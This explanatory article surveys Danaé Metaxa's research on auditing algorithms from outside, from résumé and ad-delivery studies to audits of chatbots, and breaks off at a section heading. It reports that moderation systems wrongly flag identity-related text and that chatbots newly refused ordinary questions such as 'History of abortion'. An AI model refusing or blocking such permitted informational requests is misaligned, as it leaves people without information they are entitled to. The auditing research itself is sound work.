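# Danaé Metaxa on Auditing Algorithms from the Outside

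## What is an outside audit of an algorithm, and why does Metaxa argue for it?

Danaé Metaxa teaches computer and information science at the University of Pennsylvania and leads a research group in human-computer interaction. (Metaxa uses "they"; publications before 2025 spell the first name Danaë.) They came to Pennsylvania from Stanford University. They study the software that ranks search results, fills social media feeds, picks advertisements and answers questions in chatbots.

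A researcher outside the company that runs this software can type in a query and read what comes back, but cannot inspect the code or the results that other people received. Computer scientists call such a system a black box. Its output also changes, often without notice, and no record remains of what users saw. *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2021 monograph by Metaxa, Park and colleagues, describes a way around these problems called an algorithm audit. Researchers query the system repeatedly and systematically, collect the outputs, and infer from them how it behaves and whom it affects.

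In the Penn Engineering interview *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026), Metaxa contrasts an outside audit with a financial audit, where the company has to hand over its data. AI companies reveal little, and Metaxa says they have grown less willing to work with researchers. Metaxa describes a lawyer at a human rights organisation who was negotiating a settlement with a social media platform whose content filters allegedly discriminated against some groups of users. The platform told him that it could neither reduce the bias nor track any improvement. Metaxa told him that improvement was possible and described evaluations he could demand without seeing the code.

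### From housing tests to résumés

Social scientists had long faced the same problem with landlords and employers, whose reasons for turning someone away are hard to observe. They developed the audit study, a field experiment in which researchers vary one attribute of an input, such as the name on a résumé, and compare how a decision-maker responds. Accounts of its origin differ. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms* (an earlier paper that shares the monograph's main title), credit economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace it to the 1940s, when civic groups and researchers worked together to gather evidence of discrimination, before there were civil rights statutes to enforce.

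The large housing studies of the 1970s sent testers in person. But two testers always differ in more than race, and a researcher who expects discrimination may subtly help produce it. Many researchers therefore turned to correspondence studies, in which the applicants exist only on paper. In the best-known example, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. They sent four to each employer, each under a name strongly associated with one race in birth records. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, and the gap was similar in every industry they studied.

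That study inspired one of the first well-known audits of an algorithm. In 2012 Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, searched Google for her own name to find a copy of a paper. She saw an advertisement from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, asking whether Latanya Sweeney had been arrested, although she had not been. A search for a white colleague's name brought up an advertisement from the same company that did not mention arrest.

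In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) turned this accident into an experiment. She assembled 63 first names, nearly all from the résumé study and from research on Californian birth records. According to Google's explanation of the ads, they appeared only when a search matched an exact first and last name, so she looked for real people with those first names and collected 2,184 full names. Where she could find a photograph, the person's apparent race matched the expected one for 88% of the Black-identifying names and 96% of the white-identifying names. She then searched each full name on Google and on the Reuters website, which carried ads supplied by Google.

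On the Reuters site, 60% of the Instant Checkmate advertisements for Black-identifying names used the word "arrest", against 48% for white-identifying names. The often-repeated figure that a Black-sounding name was 25% more likely to draw such an advertisement comes from the ratio of these rates (60 ÷ 48 = 1.25); the gap is 12 percentage points. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Sweeney also applied the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for employment that treats a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' success rates as evidence of adverse impact. If an advertisement without the word "arrest" counts as a success, the ratio is 40 ÷ 52, or 0.77.

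The disparity was real, but its cause is unclear. An advertiser can give Google several versions of its text for the same search. Google's software first shows them equally often, then favours whichever version attracts more clicks. Instant Checkmate may have supplied arrest advertisements mainly for Black-sounding names, or it may have supplied the same versions for everyone, and people who searched for Black-sounding names clicked on the word "arrest" more often. The company told Sweeney that it gave Google the same text for groups of last names, regardless of first name, which would suggest that clicks caused the disparity. Either explanation would produce the same results on the screen, so only the advertiser's account and Google's click records could show which is right. The answer makes no difference to someone whose prospective employer runs the search.

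### A precedent from the airlines

In one much older case, the cause did become known. American Airlines launched a computer booking system called SABRE in 1960, and by the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States were using it to book flights on most airlines. According to Sandvig and colleagues, American's staff noticed that users tended to choose the first flight listed, even when it was not the best one. A group inside the company picked sorting criteria, such as particular connecting points, that favoured American's flights. It called this "screen science". Later the favouritism became cruder, and the top result was often an American flight that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives.

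Rival airlines compiled data on these patterns, which is why Metaxa counts the episode among the earliest known AI audits. It was not an experiment like the résumé study, since nobody varied one attribute and held the rest constant. The data could show that the rankings were biased but not why, and they helped set off a federal investigation. American's president, Robert Crandall, then told Congress that preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system.

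In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board banned biased displays and required booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria and the weight of each to anyone who asked. Twenty years later the US Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* let most of the rules lapse and set the ban on display bias to expire on 31 July 2004, on the grounds that US airlines no longer owned the systems.

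### What makes a test an audit

Metaxa and colleagues say that all algorithm audits aim to find out whether a system has some deficiency, without direct access to its internals. Auditors can look for deficiencies other than discrimination. In *AI Auditing*, a lecture at Pennsylvania, Head and Metaxa give the example of a rumour that Uber charges more when a customer's phone battery is low. An auditor could test this even though it doesn't involve race or sex.

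The monograph distinguishes audits from other kinds of software testing in three ways. First, an audit studies the system and uses theory to interpret what its outputs mean for people, whereas the A/B tests that companies constantly run show users different versions of a page and record how the users behave. (Metaxa has since argued for auditing users as well.) Second, an audit's finding exists only in aggregate, whereas a programmer's test suite passes or fails case by case. In Sweeney's data, for example, "Dustin", a name given mostly to white babies, drew arrest advertisements in 81% of searches on one site and 100% on the other, so that name alone would have suggested the opposite conclusion. Third, the investigator works from outside and may proceed without the owner's consent or knowledge, though the audit still uses the owner's server time or, when it involves fake résumés, its staff's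 time.

Auditors can collect their evidence in several ways, and Sandvig and colleagues named five.

- In a code audit the auditors read the program itself, or a plain description of it.
- In a scraping audit they write software that clicks and scrolls through a site and saves what it finds; the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, describes both of these among its methods for regulators.
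- A sock-puppet audit uses programs that impersonate users, which gives the auditor the same control over inputs as a paper résumé.
- In a noninvasive user audit, volunteers disclose what a platform showed them in ordinary use. This is more realistic, but the auditor gives up experimental control.
- A crowdsourced audit recruits many people to do the testing.

The monograph's definition leaves out the code audit, because it needs the inside access that owners seldom grant.

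### Nine decisions in one audit

The monograph divides the design of an audit into nine dimensions and uses search engines as its running example. Sweeney audited what a search engine displays before this scheme existed, but still had to make a decision about each of the nine dimensions.

Sweeney began with a topic (the suggestion that a person has a criminal record) and an attribute by which it might vary (race). She then chose an algorithm to audit. Google's advertising software served both of the sites she tested, but of roughly 200 names that drew Instant Checkmate ads on both, only 42 drew the same one, so results from one site would have been a poor guide to the other. The audit also raised legal and ethical questions, because neither Google nor the advertiser had agreed to it and the names belonged to real people. Sweeney later thanked Harvard's lawyers for making publication possible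 despite legal threats.

The timing of searches can badly mislead an auditor. If Sweeney had searched all the Black-identifying names in the first week and all the white-identifying ones in the fourth, and the company had rewritten its advertisements in between, the data would have shown a racial gap that did not exist. Changes in click records could have had the same effect without any action by the company. Sweeney spread her searches over a month, from 24 September to 23 October 2012, at varying hours and on varying days of the week. Her result still describes Google only in the autumn of 2012, so an auditor who wants to know whether a pattern lasts has to measure again.

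Sweeney typed in 1,373 of the names herself and automated the rest. She saved a copy of every page because no one can retrieve past results.

Personalisation can also mislead an audit. A search engine may adjust its results to a user's location and past searches, so a researcher who spends an afternoon looking up arrest records may start to see more advertisements about arrests and wrongly attribute them to the names she searched. To reduce this risk, Sweeney cleared her browser's stored data before each search and searched from different parts of the country, using different browsers and machines. But almost nobody browses with no history, so her figures describe what the system shows a new user, and regular users may see something different.

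The layout of the page matters because people favour what comes first, as American Airlines had found. Instant Checkmate held the top advertising slot in almost half of the Reuters searches. For the analysis, Sweeney counted an advertisement as negative if it contained "arrest" or "criminal", and compared the two groups with a chi-square test, a standard check on whether two proportions differ by more than chance. The final step was communication, and she published the paper and made the data public. Head and Metaxa mention two other audiences, the general public and the company itself.

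### Taking sides and staying impartial

Metaxa and colleagues write that the algorithms they study are "neither inevitable nor unchanging". People build and use these algorithms, and an audit can change them and, in turn, the society around them. They therefore do not present auditing as neutral measurement, and they see both risk and opportunity in its influence. They ask auditors to consider the social impact of their work as seriously as its technique, starting with the choice of what to audit.

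Research ethics gives another reason to choose topics this way. Audits deceive people and waste their time without their consent. Sandvig and colleagues explain that scholars have tolerated this only because the evidence is so valuable to society. They describe a Columbia University business professor who, to study customer service, wrote to New York restaurants in 2001 with an invented complaint of food poisoning. Two dozen owners sued. If the importance of the question is what justifies the method, an auditor can't justify using it to study a trivial one.

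The monograph's chapter on activism also contains a section on the importance of impartiality. An auditor can be both activist and impartial by choosing a question out of conviction without letting that conviction influence the answer. Sweeney had a personal stake in her question, but her stated hypothesis was that the advertisements did not differ by race, and her study's design could have confirmed it.

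Vecchione and colleagues worry instead about who takes part. In the community self-surveys of the 1940s and 1950s, residents collected the data themselves, and some groups later met with the businesses they had tested. Participation was meant to build trust in the results and pressure for reform. Correspondence studies became larger and more rigorous, but they no longer needed the residents and measured less of the process. One review of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in hiring found only 13 that followed applicants as far as a job offer, although substantial further discrimination occurs after the callback. Sweeney's audit is limited in the same way, since it stops at the advertisement and does not follow any employer who read it.

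Algorithm audits improve on earlier audits in one way, because they examine a known company, such as Google. A study that sends each employer a single résumé can measure discrimination across a labour market but may not identify which employers are responsible. The loss of public participation is harder to defend in Metaxa's method, because one researcher with a browser can do the whole audit. But if the work is handed back to the public, complaints can lead to official inquiries without any sampling or controls. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, and others reported the same. New York's financial regulator investigated and cleared Apple.

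In *Making Algorithms Public* (2024), Geiger, Tandon and colleagues question the standard that an audit applies. They distinguish matters of fact, which an audit tries to settle, from matters of concern, where people disagree about what the question is. One of their cases is COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants on their risk of rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. When one group has a higher rearrest rate, an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both tests, so the result of an audit depends on which test the auditor chooses.

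In another case, Christo Wilson, who co-wrote the monograph, and his team audited Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with psychological games. The company cooperated and gave them access to its source code. They checked whether its software enforced the four-fifths rule and found that it did. By prior agreement, they did not ask whether the games were a reasonable way to choose employees, and they did not test combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. Pymetrics then advertised itself as independently audited. Critics objected that the company had helped set the scope of its own audit.

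This objection also applies to external audits, though less strongly. An outside auditor isn't bound by the company's terms but still has to pick a measure, and there is no impartial way to choose one. It is better to state the standard openly and defend it, as Sweeney did with the four-fifths rule, so that readers who reject it can still use the counts.

Some systems are hard for outsiders to test directly. ShotSpotter places microphones in city neighbourhoods to detect gunfire, and testing it would mean firing a gun, or making a similar sound, and waiting for the police. Auditors used police records instead and found that 86% of responses to its alerts over 21 months ended with no reported crime. According to a report commissioned by the company in response, shots may still have been fired in those cases. But many residents were asking why the microphones were in their streets, which even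 a perfect accuracy score would not have explained.

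## What have the audits of search engines and language models found?

Metaxa's audits began with search engines and later moved to language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The method stayed much the same, but judging the output became harder. While an auditor can compare one list of links with another, they have to know the right answer to tell whether a chatbot's answer is wrong.

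In an early project, *The Web Is Flat* (2016), Metaxa and three co-authors collected roughly 200,000 webpages on 21 topics and compared each topic's popularity online with representative national surveys. Rare experiences were overrepresented online by a median factor of seven, while common ones appeared at 0.7 times their real frequency. This gap is unsurprising, because people write about what is unusual, but it shows that counts of online content mean little without something to compare them with.

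### Election searches in 2018

In *Search Media and Elections* (2019), Metaxa, Joon Sung Park and two others studied what voters would find if they looked up the candidates on their ballot. They searched Google daily for every candidate for federal office in the 2018 US midterm elections and collected more than 4 million URLs over six months.

They scored the results by domain, the part of a web address that identifies the site, using existing measures of political partisanship. Such measures are usually based on a site's audience. If Republicans share links to a site much more often than Democrats do, the site and every page on it get a Republican-leaning score. The score doesn't depend on a page's content, so a conservative site's attack on a Democrat counts the same as its praise for a Republican. Sites that people in both parties use, such as Twitter, tend to score near the middle, even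 though a candidate's own Twitter account is highly partisan.

By this measure, the trends were largely similar for candidates of the two major parties. This is some evidence against the complaint that Google favours one side, though similar sources can still carry very different stories. But results differed substantially between incumbents and challengers. An incumbent usually has an official government page and years of press coverage, and a challenger may have neither, so Google could treat both alike and still produce a gap. The auditors couldn't rule this out, because they couldn't change a challenger into an incumbent and search again, the way a résumé study swaps one name for another.

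### Who appears in image results

*An Image of Society* (2021), by Metaxa, Gan and colleagues, is about representation, meaning how often and in what way groups of people appear in a system's output. The team searched for images of common occupations and compared the people shown with the 2020 US workforce. For an occupation in which half the workers were women, women made up about 42% of the people in the images. For one in which 22% of workers were people of colour, people of colour made up about 16% of those shown. The figures for women had barely improved since a similar audit in 2015.

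These are shortfalls against the workforce, but an auditor could also use the population or parity (equal numbers of each group) as the baseline. If women hold 20% of the jobs in an occupation and make up 30% of the people in its image results, they are over-represented compared with the workforce but under-represented compared with the population. Population share and parity are nearly the same for gender but far apart for race. Black Americans are about 13% of the population, while parity among four racial groups would be 25%.

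A baseline also depends on who is counted as a person of colour. A workforce share of 22% is close to the figure in US labour statistics that classify workers by race alone, which counts most Hispanic workers as white. In the 2020 census, about 42% of the population was Hispanic or not white. Results that show 16% people of colour are 6 percentage points below the first figure and 26 below the second.

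The right baseline depends on the complaint. Someone who objects that image search gives a false picture of who does a job should compare the results with the workforce. Results that accurately reproduce decades of exclusion would also pass that test. Someone else may worry that a girl who searches for "engineer" will see hardly any women. That person would want a baseline closer to parity, whatever the workforce looks like.

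The second half of the study tested whether that worry is justified. Metaxa and colleagues showed people search results with different proportions of women and people of colour, then asked for their impressions of the occupation and whether they would belong in it. Both proportions affected the answers, as did the participant's own race and gender. In an earlier experiment, Metaxa and others had made two webpages with identical content for an introductory computer science course, one in a style that people perceived as masculine. Young women who saw that page reported less sense of belonging and less interest in the course, while young men showed no similar effect. Neither experiment measured participants' later career choices. But if images influence who enters an occupation, today's workforce is a poor standard for judging them, because such images may have partly shaped it.

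Audits of hiring can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing people with the same qualifications. Head and Metaxa cite a 2018 audit of sites where recruiters search for résumés, which found a slight penalty for female names after controlling for everything else.

### Résumés and GPT

In *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024), Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, including Metaxa, applied the résumé study to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT. They asked the model to rate résumés for ten occupations under 32 names, four for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. The ratings showed some biases that matched stereotypes.

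The researchers then gave the model a name and asked it to write a résumé. Its résumés for women listed less experience, and those for Asian and Hispanic names contained signs of immigration, such as foreign education or non-native English. This second test can reveal associations that the first misses, because a model that gives matched résumés equal scores may still invent different backgrounds for different names. It is also further from a real hiring decision, since few employers use a chatbot to generate résumés.

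GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its results can't be used to predict the size or even the direction of bias in models from late 2026. The audit's design is still useful because anyone can send the same names and prompts to a newer model.

### Filters and refusals

AI companies also run filters that block text they consider harmful. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2025), Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, including Metaxa, tested five such services. They found that the services wrongly flagged acceptable text about nine identity groups more often than other acceptable text. The reasons for flagging varied by group. The services were more likely to flag text about disability as related to self-harm or health, and text about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful.

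Measuring an error rate of this kind requires a ground truth, an independently established set of correct answers. Here the "correct" answer is a judgement that some text is acceptable, and people disagree about which text is. The comparison between groups is more reliable than any single error rate if the people who labelled the text were equally strict about every group.

Companies can change what their models refuse to discuss without telling anyone. To track such changes, Dai, Lurie and colleagues, including Metaxa, built AI Watchman, which repeats queries about hundreds of social issues over time and records the refusals (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). New refusals appeared around early September 2025 for "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The stated reasons included dangerous procedural details and instructions on dosage.

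OpenAI had announced no change of policy on abortion. That week, Texas legislators debated and passed a bill that bans abortion medication and lets private individuals sue its distributors. Dai and colleagues mention a possible connection but say they can only speculate. Some of the new refusals may also be chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different tries and their system sent each query only once per round. Several refusals on one subject are better evidence than one, but repeating the queries within each round would have made the evidence stronger.

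### Chatbots on abortion law

A wrong answer is harder for a user to notice than a refusal because it looks much like a right one. The audit with the most serious implications concerns US abortion law, which has varied widely between states since the Supreme Court ended the federal constitutional right to abortion in June 2022. The *Abortion in the United States Dashboard* from KFF, a health policy organisation, lists 13 states that banned abortion as of 16 November 2026. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, counts another 28 that ban it after a certain point in pregnancy. Kelly Baden, a vice president at Guttmacher, told Salon (2026) that understanding the law can feel like it takes a law degree, and that AI has complicated matters further.

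Ro Encarnación and Metaxa began with a small pilot in three states. Alabama bans abortion, Pennsylvania allows it until 24 weeks with many conditions, and New Jersey sets no limit. Their paper, *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*, describes six questions inspired by Reddit posts. Three were about the waiting periods that some states require between a first consultation and the procedure, and the other three were about restrictions in general.

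The researchers asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash each question three times per state, clearing the browser history and the chatbot's memory after every run. They also asked four of the questions with an instruction to answer only yes or no. This produced 108 long answers and 72 short ones.

They wrote out the correct answer to each question for each state, using KFF, Guttmacher, the Center for Reproductive Rights (a legal advocacy group) and the states' own websites. They then graded the long answers against these by hand and found that 34% contained false or misleading information and 45% left out relevant law.

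New Jersey had the largest number of incorrect answers. In one, ChatGPT described a mandatory 24-hour waiting period, which New Jersey does not have. But only 2 of the 36 long answers about New Jersey were incomplete, compared with 22 for Alabama and 25 for Pennsylvania. New Jersey has few restrictions, so there are few for an answer to omit. A ranking of the states therefore depends on whether the auditor cares more about false statements or omissions.

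Some of the grading was harsh. Two of the yes-or-no questions asked about a D&C, a procedure that doctors use for abortions and other purposes, without mentioning abortion. For Alabama, the auditors accepted only a refusal to answer these questions without more information, although the prompt had told the model to say yes or no. They also marked long answers as inconsistent if their cited sources differed, even when the content matched, and only 19% of the sets of three answers passed. Encarnación and Metaxa defend the rule about sources, arguing that people who ask the same question about abortion access should get the same sources.

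The full audit covers all 50 states. The team presented it in 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Its ground truth records the law on different types of procedure and specific restrictions, including limits by week of pregnancy and exceptions for sexual assault. The team collected thousands of answers from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to questions that real people might ask. Metaxa told Penn Engineering that average accuracy across the states was around 78%, but it fell to 44% in North Dakota and reached 99% in Vermont. People in states with more restrictions also tend to get worse information about them, which Metaxa calls a "double burden".

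North Dakota's score depends on when the chatbots were tested. According to the Guttmacher Institute, the state reinstated its total abortion ban in late 2025. A chatbot that described a total ban before then would have been wrong, but the same answer would be right today.

### Why restrictive states did worse

The pilot had found nearly the opposite pattern, with Alabama scoring best on the yes-or-no questions and New Jersey worst. A sample of three states and a handful of questions can give misleading results, but the wording may also explain the difference. In the pilot, "yes" meant that a restriction existed, which was usually true in Alabama and false in New Jersey. If the full audit mostly asked whether a person could get an abortion, "yes" would be right in Vermont and often wrong in Texas. A chatbot that tends to answer "yes" would then produce both patterns, even if it had little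 information about the states' laws. Auditors can detect this tendency by asking both whether something is legal and whether it is illegal.

Restrictive abortion laws are also harder to describe. One answer covers every week of pregnancy in a state with no limit, but a state with a six-week limit and an exception for rape needs several answers, any of which could be wrong.

Another possible cause is the amount of text about a state's law in the models' training data. *Place Matters* (2025), a study of invented legal facts in chatbot answers, reports an error rate of 56% for Australian family law, which is mostly national, and 68% for crime and traffic law, which is mostly set by the state of New South Wales. The study suggests that models may do worse on laws that appear less often in their training data. That could worsen the score of North Dakota, which has a small population, but Vermont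 has even fewer people and had the best score.

Information that is out of date or from the wrong state is a more likely problem. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026) tested Claude and GPT on figures in state policy for pregnant women, infants and parents. Both models were right in 48–68% of responses about pregnancy and infants, but in only 21–28% of those about parents, where the usual mistake was to give a figure from an earlier year. Claude gave another state's figure in 12.7% of its responses, and GPT did so in 19.9%. When asked about infants in New Mexico, for example, GPT gave the figure for New York. Chatbots could easily make both mistakes about abortion law, which has changed quickly and differs between states.

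Looking up current information helps with the first mistake, and newer chatbots can be good at it. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 test of six commercial chatbots on 2,100 questions about that day's news. Many answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but their accuracy fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. People who are unsure of the law are likely to ask such questions. For example, someone in New Jersey might ask how long the waiting period is, which assumes there is one.

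### How many people could be misled

Metaxa told Penn Engineering that, on an extremely conservative estimate, chatbots could be misinforming more than 1.3 million people at any one time. The team reached this figure by combining the audit's results with national data on pregnancies by state and week.

As Metaxa describes it, the estimate of 1.3 million depends on how many people are pregnant, not on how many of them ask a chatbot, so it is best read as the number who would get a wrong answer if all of them asked. Even then it looks high. The United States has about 3.6 million births a year, so roughly 3 million people are pregnant at any moment, and 22% of them is about 660,000. The total would be higher because errors are more common in restrictive states, some of which have large populations. But reaching 1.3 million would require an error rate above 40% across all current pregnancies,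 or a count over a longer period.

The number who ask is probably much smaller. Encarnación and Metaxa cite a 2024 survey in which one in six adults used language models for important searches, such as for medical information. If that share held for the 1.3 million, about 220,000 of them would use language models this way, and many of those would never ask about abortion law.

A count of pregnant chatbot users is probably too low, because partners, parents and friends also ask, and Google shows AI-written summaries to people who only meant to search. Demand may also be highest where the answers are worst. After the 2022 ruling, searches for abortion-related terms rose by 42% in states with immediate bans compared with states that protect access.

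Some people rely on the answers. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), an interview study, participants frequently made health decisions based solely on what a chatbot told them. *Repro Legal Helpline Report 2026* (Ling, Guichardo and colleagues, 2026) lists confusion and misinformation from AI among the emerging trends at a legal helpline for people dealing with pregnancy and abortion.

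A single total also hides the difference between two kinds of error. Someone who is wrongly told that abortion is legal may lose time they need to travel to another state, or run into legal trouble, while someone who is wrongly told it is illegal may give up on care they could have had nearby.

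## Why does Metaxa want users audited as well as the algorithm?

Auditors can count a chatbot's wrong answers about abortion law, but the harm depends on what people do after reading them. In 2021 Metaxa and colleagues left that question to theory and called research on the user "neither necessary nor sufficient". Metaxa's emphasis had changed by 2023, when *The Future of Algorithm Auditing is Sociotechnical*, Princeton CITP's announcement of a talk by Metaxa, described users as "integral and dynamic parts of the system" whom auditors should study alongside the software.

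Lam, Pandit and colleagues make the full argument in *Sociotechnical Audits*, a 2023 paper with Metaxa as senior author. They argue that auditing the software alone misses the users' part in the system, because people adapt to what the software shows them and the software adapts to what they click. A sociotechnical audit therefore combines an algorithm audit with a user audit, which changes what a person sees and records how the person responds.

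Metaxa's image search study had already included both kinds of audit, one after the other. Lam and colleagues wanted to audit users during their ordinary browsing, over a longer period.

Metaxa accepts that some audits can leave users out. The arrest advertisements Sweeney studied were plainly harmful, whether or not anyone measured readers' reactions. In other cases a user audit would be unethical. ProPublica, for example, could not have asked judges to sentence real defendants using several different risk scores just to see how the sentences changed.

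### Swapping advertisements

Advertising companies justify collecting personal data by saying that people respond better to advertisements chosen for them. This is a claim about people as much as software, so an auditor who only collects advertisements can't test it.

Lam and colleagues built Intervenr, a browser extension linked to a web application. The extension detects and records the ads on a page, and can replace them before the user sees them. Participants could review everything it had collected and delete any of it, and a quarter of them deleted something. All of them lived in the United States and used Chrome on a laptop or desktop computer. Of the 402 people who enrolled, 244 finished.

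In the first week, the extension only recorded advertisements, views and clicks. The team also randomly assigned each participant a partner. In the second week, the extension replaced each advertisement that loaded with one from the partner's collection. Each replacement had already been shown to a real person, so the swap kept the advertisements realistic and changed only who saw them.

Participants filled in a survey after each week. It began with a collage of up to 40 ads they had seen that week and asked, on 7-point scales, how interested they were in the ads and how well the ads represented them. It then asked about up to 24 individual ads. Even in the first survey, these included some of their partner's ads, which they had not yet seen.

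People preferred their own advertisements to a stranger's. Average interest fell from 3.89 after the first week, just below the neutral score of 4, to 2.74 after the second, and the score for feeling represented fell from 4.10 to 2.77.

The partner's advertisements were also targeted, just at someone else, so the study didn't quite compare targeted with untargeted advertising. An advertisement for shoes that a stranger looked at yesterday may be less interesting than one chosen at random. The study also couldn't measure the effect on sales, because participants clicked only 123 of about 315,000 advertisements, far too few to compare.

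### How much does familiarity explain?

Between the two surveys, participants' interest in their partner's advertisements rose by 16.9% on average, and their feeling of being represented by those advertisements rose by 17.7%. Interest in their own advertisements fell by 1.6%. Lam and colleagues conclude that people got used to new advertisements within a week, so repeated exposure may account for part of targeting's success. If so, they argue, the industry may not need such invasive surveillance.

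Every participant went through the swap, so there was no control group to show how ratings would have changed without it. People may rate advertisements more generously the second time they take a survey. Ratings of participants' own advertisements stayed nearly constant, which counts against this explanation, because a general rise in generosity should have lifted those too. But participants had stopped seeing their own advertisements in the browser, and the loss of familiarity could have offset a general rise.

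In the team's overall statistical model, the study phase had a significant effect on whether people recognised advertisements, but not on interest or on feeling represented. The non-significant results count less against the claim than they seem to, because the model tested whether ratings of all the advertisements together changed between the surveys. A rise for the partner's advertisements could disappear in that average if ratings of participants' own stayed flat. Testing the claim required an interaction term, which would let the change differ between the two kinds of advertisement, and the model had none. The paper reports no other significance test for the 16.9% rise, so chance remains a possible explanation.

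After the swap, participants also slightly preferred advertisements they had not seen, though familiarity would be expected to have the opposite effect. The survey's design can explain this. In the second week, participants saw only their partner's advertisements, and the unseen ones included their own. Since people liked their own better, the unseen group could score higher even if seeing an advertisement made people like it more. The ratings in the appendix fit this explanation. Ratings of seen advertisements fell between the surveys, when the partner's replaced the participant's own, while ratings of unseen ones stayed roughly stable.

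A fairer comparison would be between the partner's advertisements that a participant saw and those that loaded further down the page, out of view. The team collected ratings of both but did not report this comparison.

The size of the rise is also unclear. The paper equates it with more than one point on the 7-point scale, but participants' average interest in the partner's advertisements was 2.93 in the second week, and a 16.9% rise to that level is only about 0.4 points. Even that may be too high if the team averaged each person's percentage change. For example, if one person's rating goes from 1 to 2 (up 100%) and another's goes from 2 to 1 (down 50%), the average change is a 25% rise, although their combined rating is the same as before.

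Familiarity is therefore a plausible explanation, but there is little evidence for it. A control group that kept its own advertisements for both weeks and rated a stranger's twice would have tested it directly. Familiarity also can't be the whole explanation on these data, because after a week of exposure participants still rated their partner's advertisements well below the 3.72 they had given their own.

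Lam and colleagues think they probably underestimated the effect. Intervenr works only in a desktop browser, so participants almost certainly kept seeing their usual ads on their phones. The team also relied on participants' reports that they rarely switched the extension off. Two weeks is too short to show whether people's adjustment would level off or reverse, and the team recommends studies of four weeks or more.

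### Who lost most

Ratings fell more for some participants than for others once they saw a partner's advertisements, which complicates the case for ending targeting. The table gives participants' average ratings of their own advertisements after the first week, and the size of the drop.

| Group | Interest, week 1 | Change | Felt represented, week 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.69 | −0.93 | 3.81 | −1.01 |
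| Women | 4.06 | −1.34 | 4.28 | −1.57 |
| Non-binary people | 3.53 | −1.33 | 4.47 | −2.13 |
| White | 3.70 | −1.06 | 3.95 | −1.18 |
| Asian | 3.84 | −1.22 | 4.16 | −1.49 |
| Hispanic | 3.75 | −1.25 | 3.92 | −1.58 |
| Black | 5.00 | −1.50 | 4.93 | −1.80 |

Men and white participants lost the least on both measures. Lam and colleagues suggest that personalisation may be worth more to people outside the social "default", and that removing all targeting could be the wrong policy for some of them. The statistical evidence for this pattern is limited. Race and gender in combination had a significant effect on the loss of interest, but neither had a significant effect on the loss of feeling represented. Only 13 participants were non-binary and only 30 were Black.

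Random pairing may also have widened the racial gap. About 62% of participants were white, so a white participant usually had a white partner, while a Black participant rarely had a Black one. If ads differ by race, the swap changed what Black participants saw more than what white participants saw. Random pairing can't explain the gap between men and women, who took part in similar numbers.

Users can also rate only the advertisements they receive. Earlier audits found that Facebook's tools let advertisers discriminate in who saw their job and housing advertisements. A woman who never receives an advertisement for a well-paid job can't report that it is missing, so a survey of users would not reveal the problem, but an audit of the algorithm could.

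### Two timelines on X

A later study from Metaxa's group, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), used a stronger design. It compared the two timelines on X, formerly Twitter. An algorithm fills the "For You" timeline, partly with posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, while "Following" shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first.

In the first week, software in the participants' browsers recorded what they saw. In the second week it restricted each person to one of the timelines, chosen at random, and in the third week it switched them to the other. Because the order was random, a general change from one week to the next is unlikely to explain the results. The team ran the study in late 2023 and analysed about 846,000 posts seen by 243 people.

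They scored links to news sites using ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company that grades outlets for political slant and reliability. The Following timeline carried more news than the algorithmic one (3.26% of posts, against 0.94%). Its sources were also more extreme and closer to the user's own views, the opposite of what they had expected. The difference in reliability was not statistically significant, though the paper's abstract calls the algorithm's news "slightly more reliable".

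The findings on extremity and on matching politics overlap. To measure the match, the team multiplied the user's ideology by the outlet's slant, so an "extremely liberal" user (−3) who saw a link to the New York Times (−8.13) scored 24.39. This score rises when like-minded sources become more extreme, even if the user sees no more of them.

Users choose whom to follow, so the results suggest that some of the one-sidedness on X came from its users rather than its algorithm. This would be hard to show with fake accounts, because the researcher decides whom they follow. Earlier audits with fake accounts found that Twitter's algorithm slightly favoured low-quality news, but they took place before Elon Musk bought the company, so changes to the platform could also explain why their results differed.

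The algorithm held people's attention. Participants loaded about 700 more posts in the For You week than in the Following week, and liked, reposted or commented about 20 more times. Their opinions barely changed, though. People's estimates of the slant of their own news tracked what they had seen, but this didn't change their view of whether X favours liberals or conservatives. Wang and colleagues say a week on each timeline may have been too short to change such views.

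Participants were most satisfied in the first week, when they could still switch between timelines, as 43% of them did. Auditing users therefore has a drawback, because the experiment itself can annoy them and change how they behave.

The sample was 68% male and leaned Democratic, and the software recorded only desktop browsing. The scores apply to whole sites, as in Metaxa's study of election searches, and they miss any political post without a news link. Two-thirds of the posts people saw in the first week came from other parts of X, such as profile pages.

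### Users who run the audit

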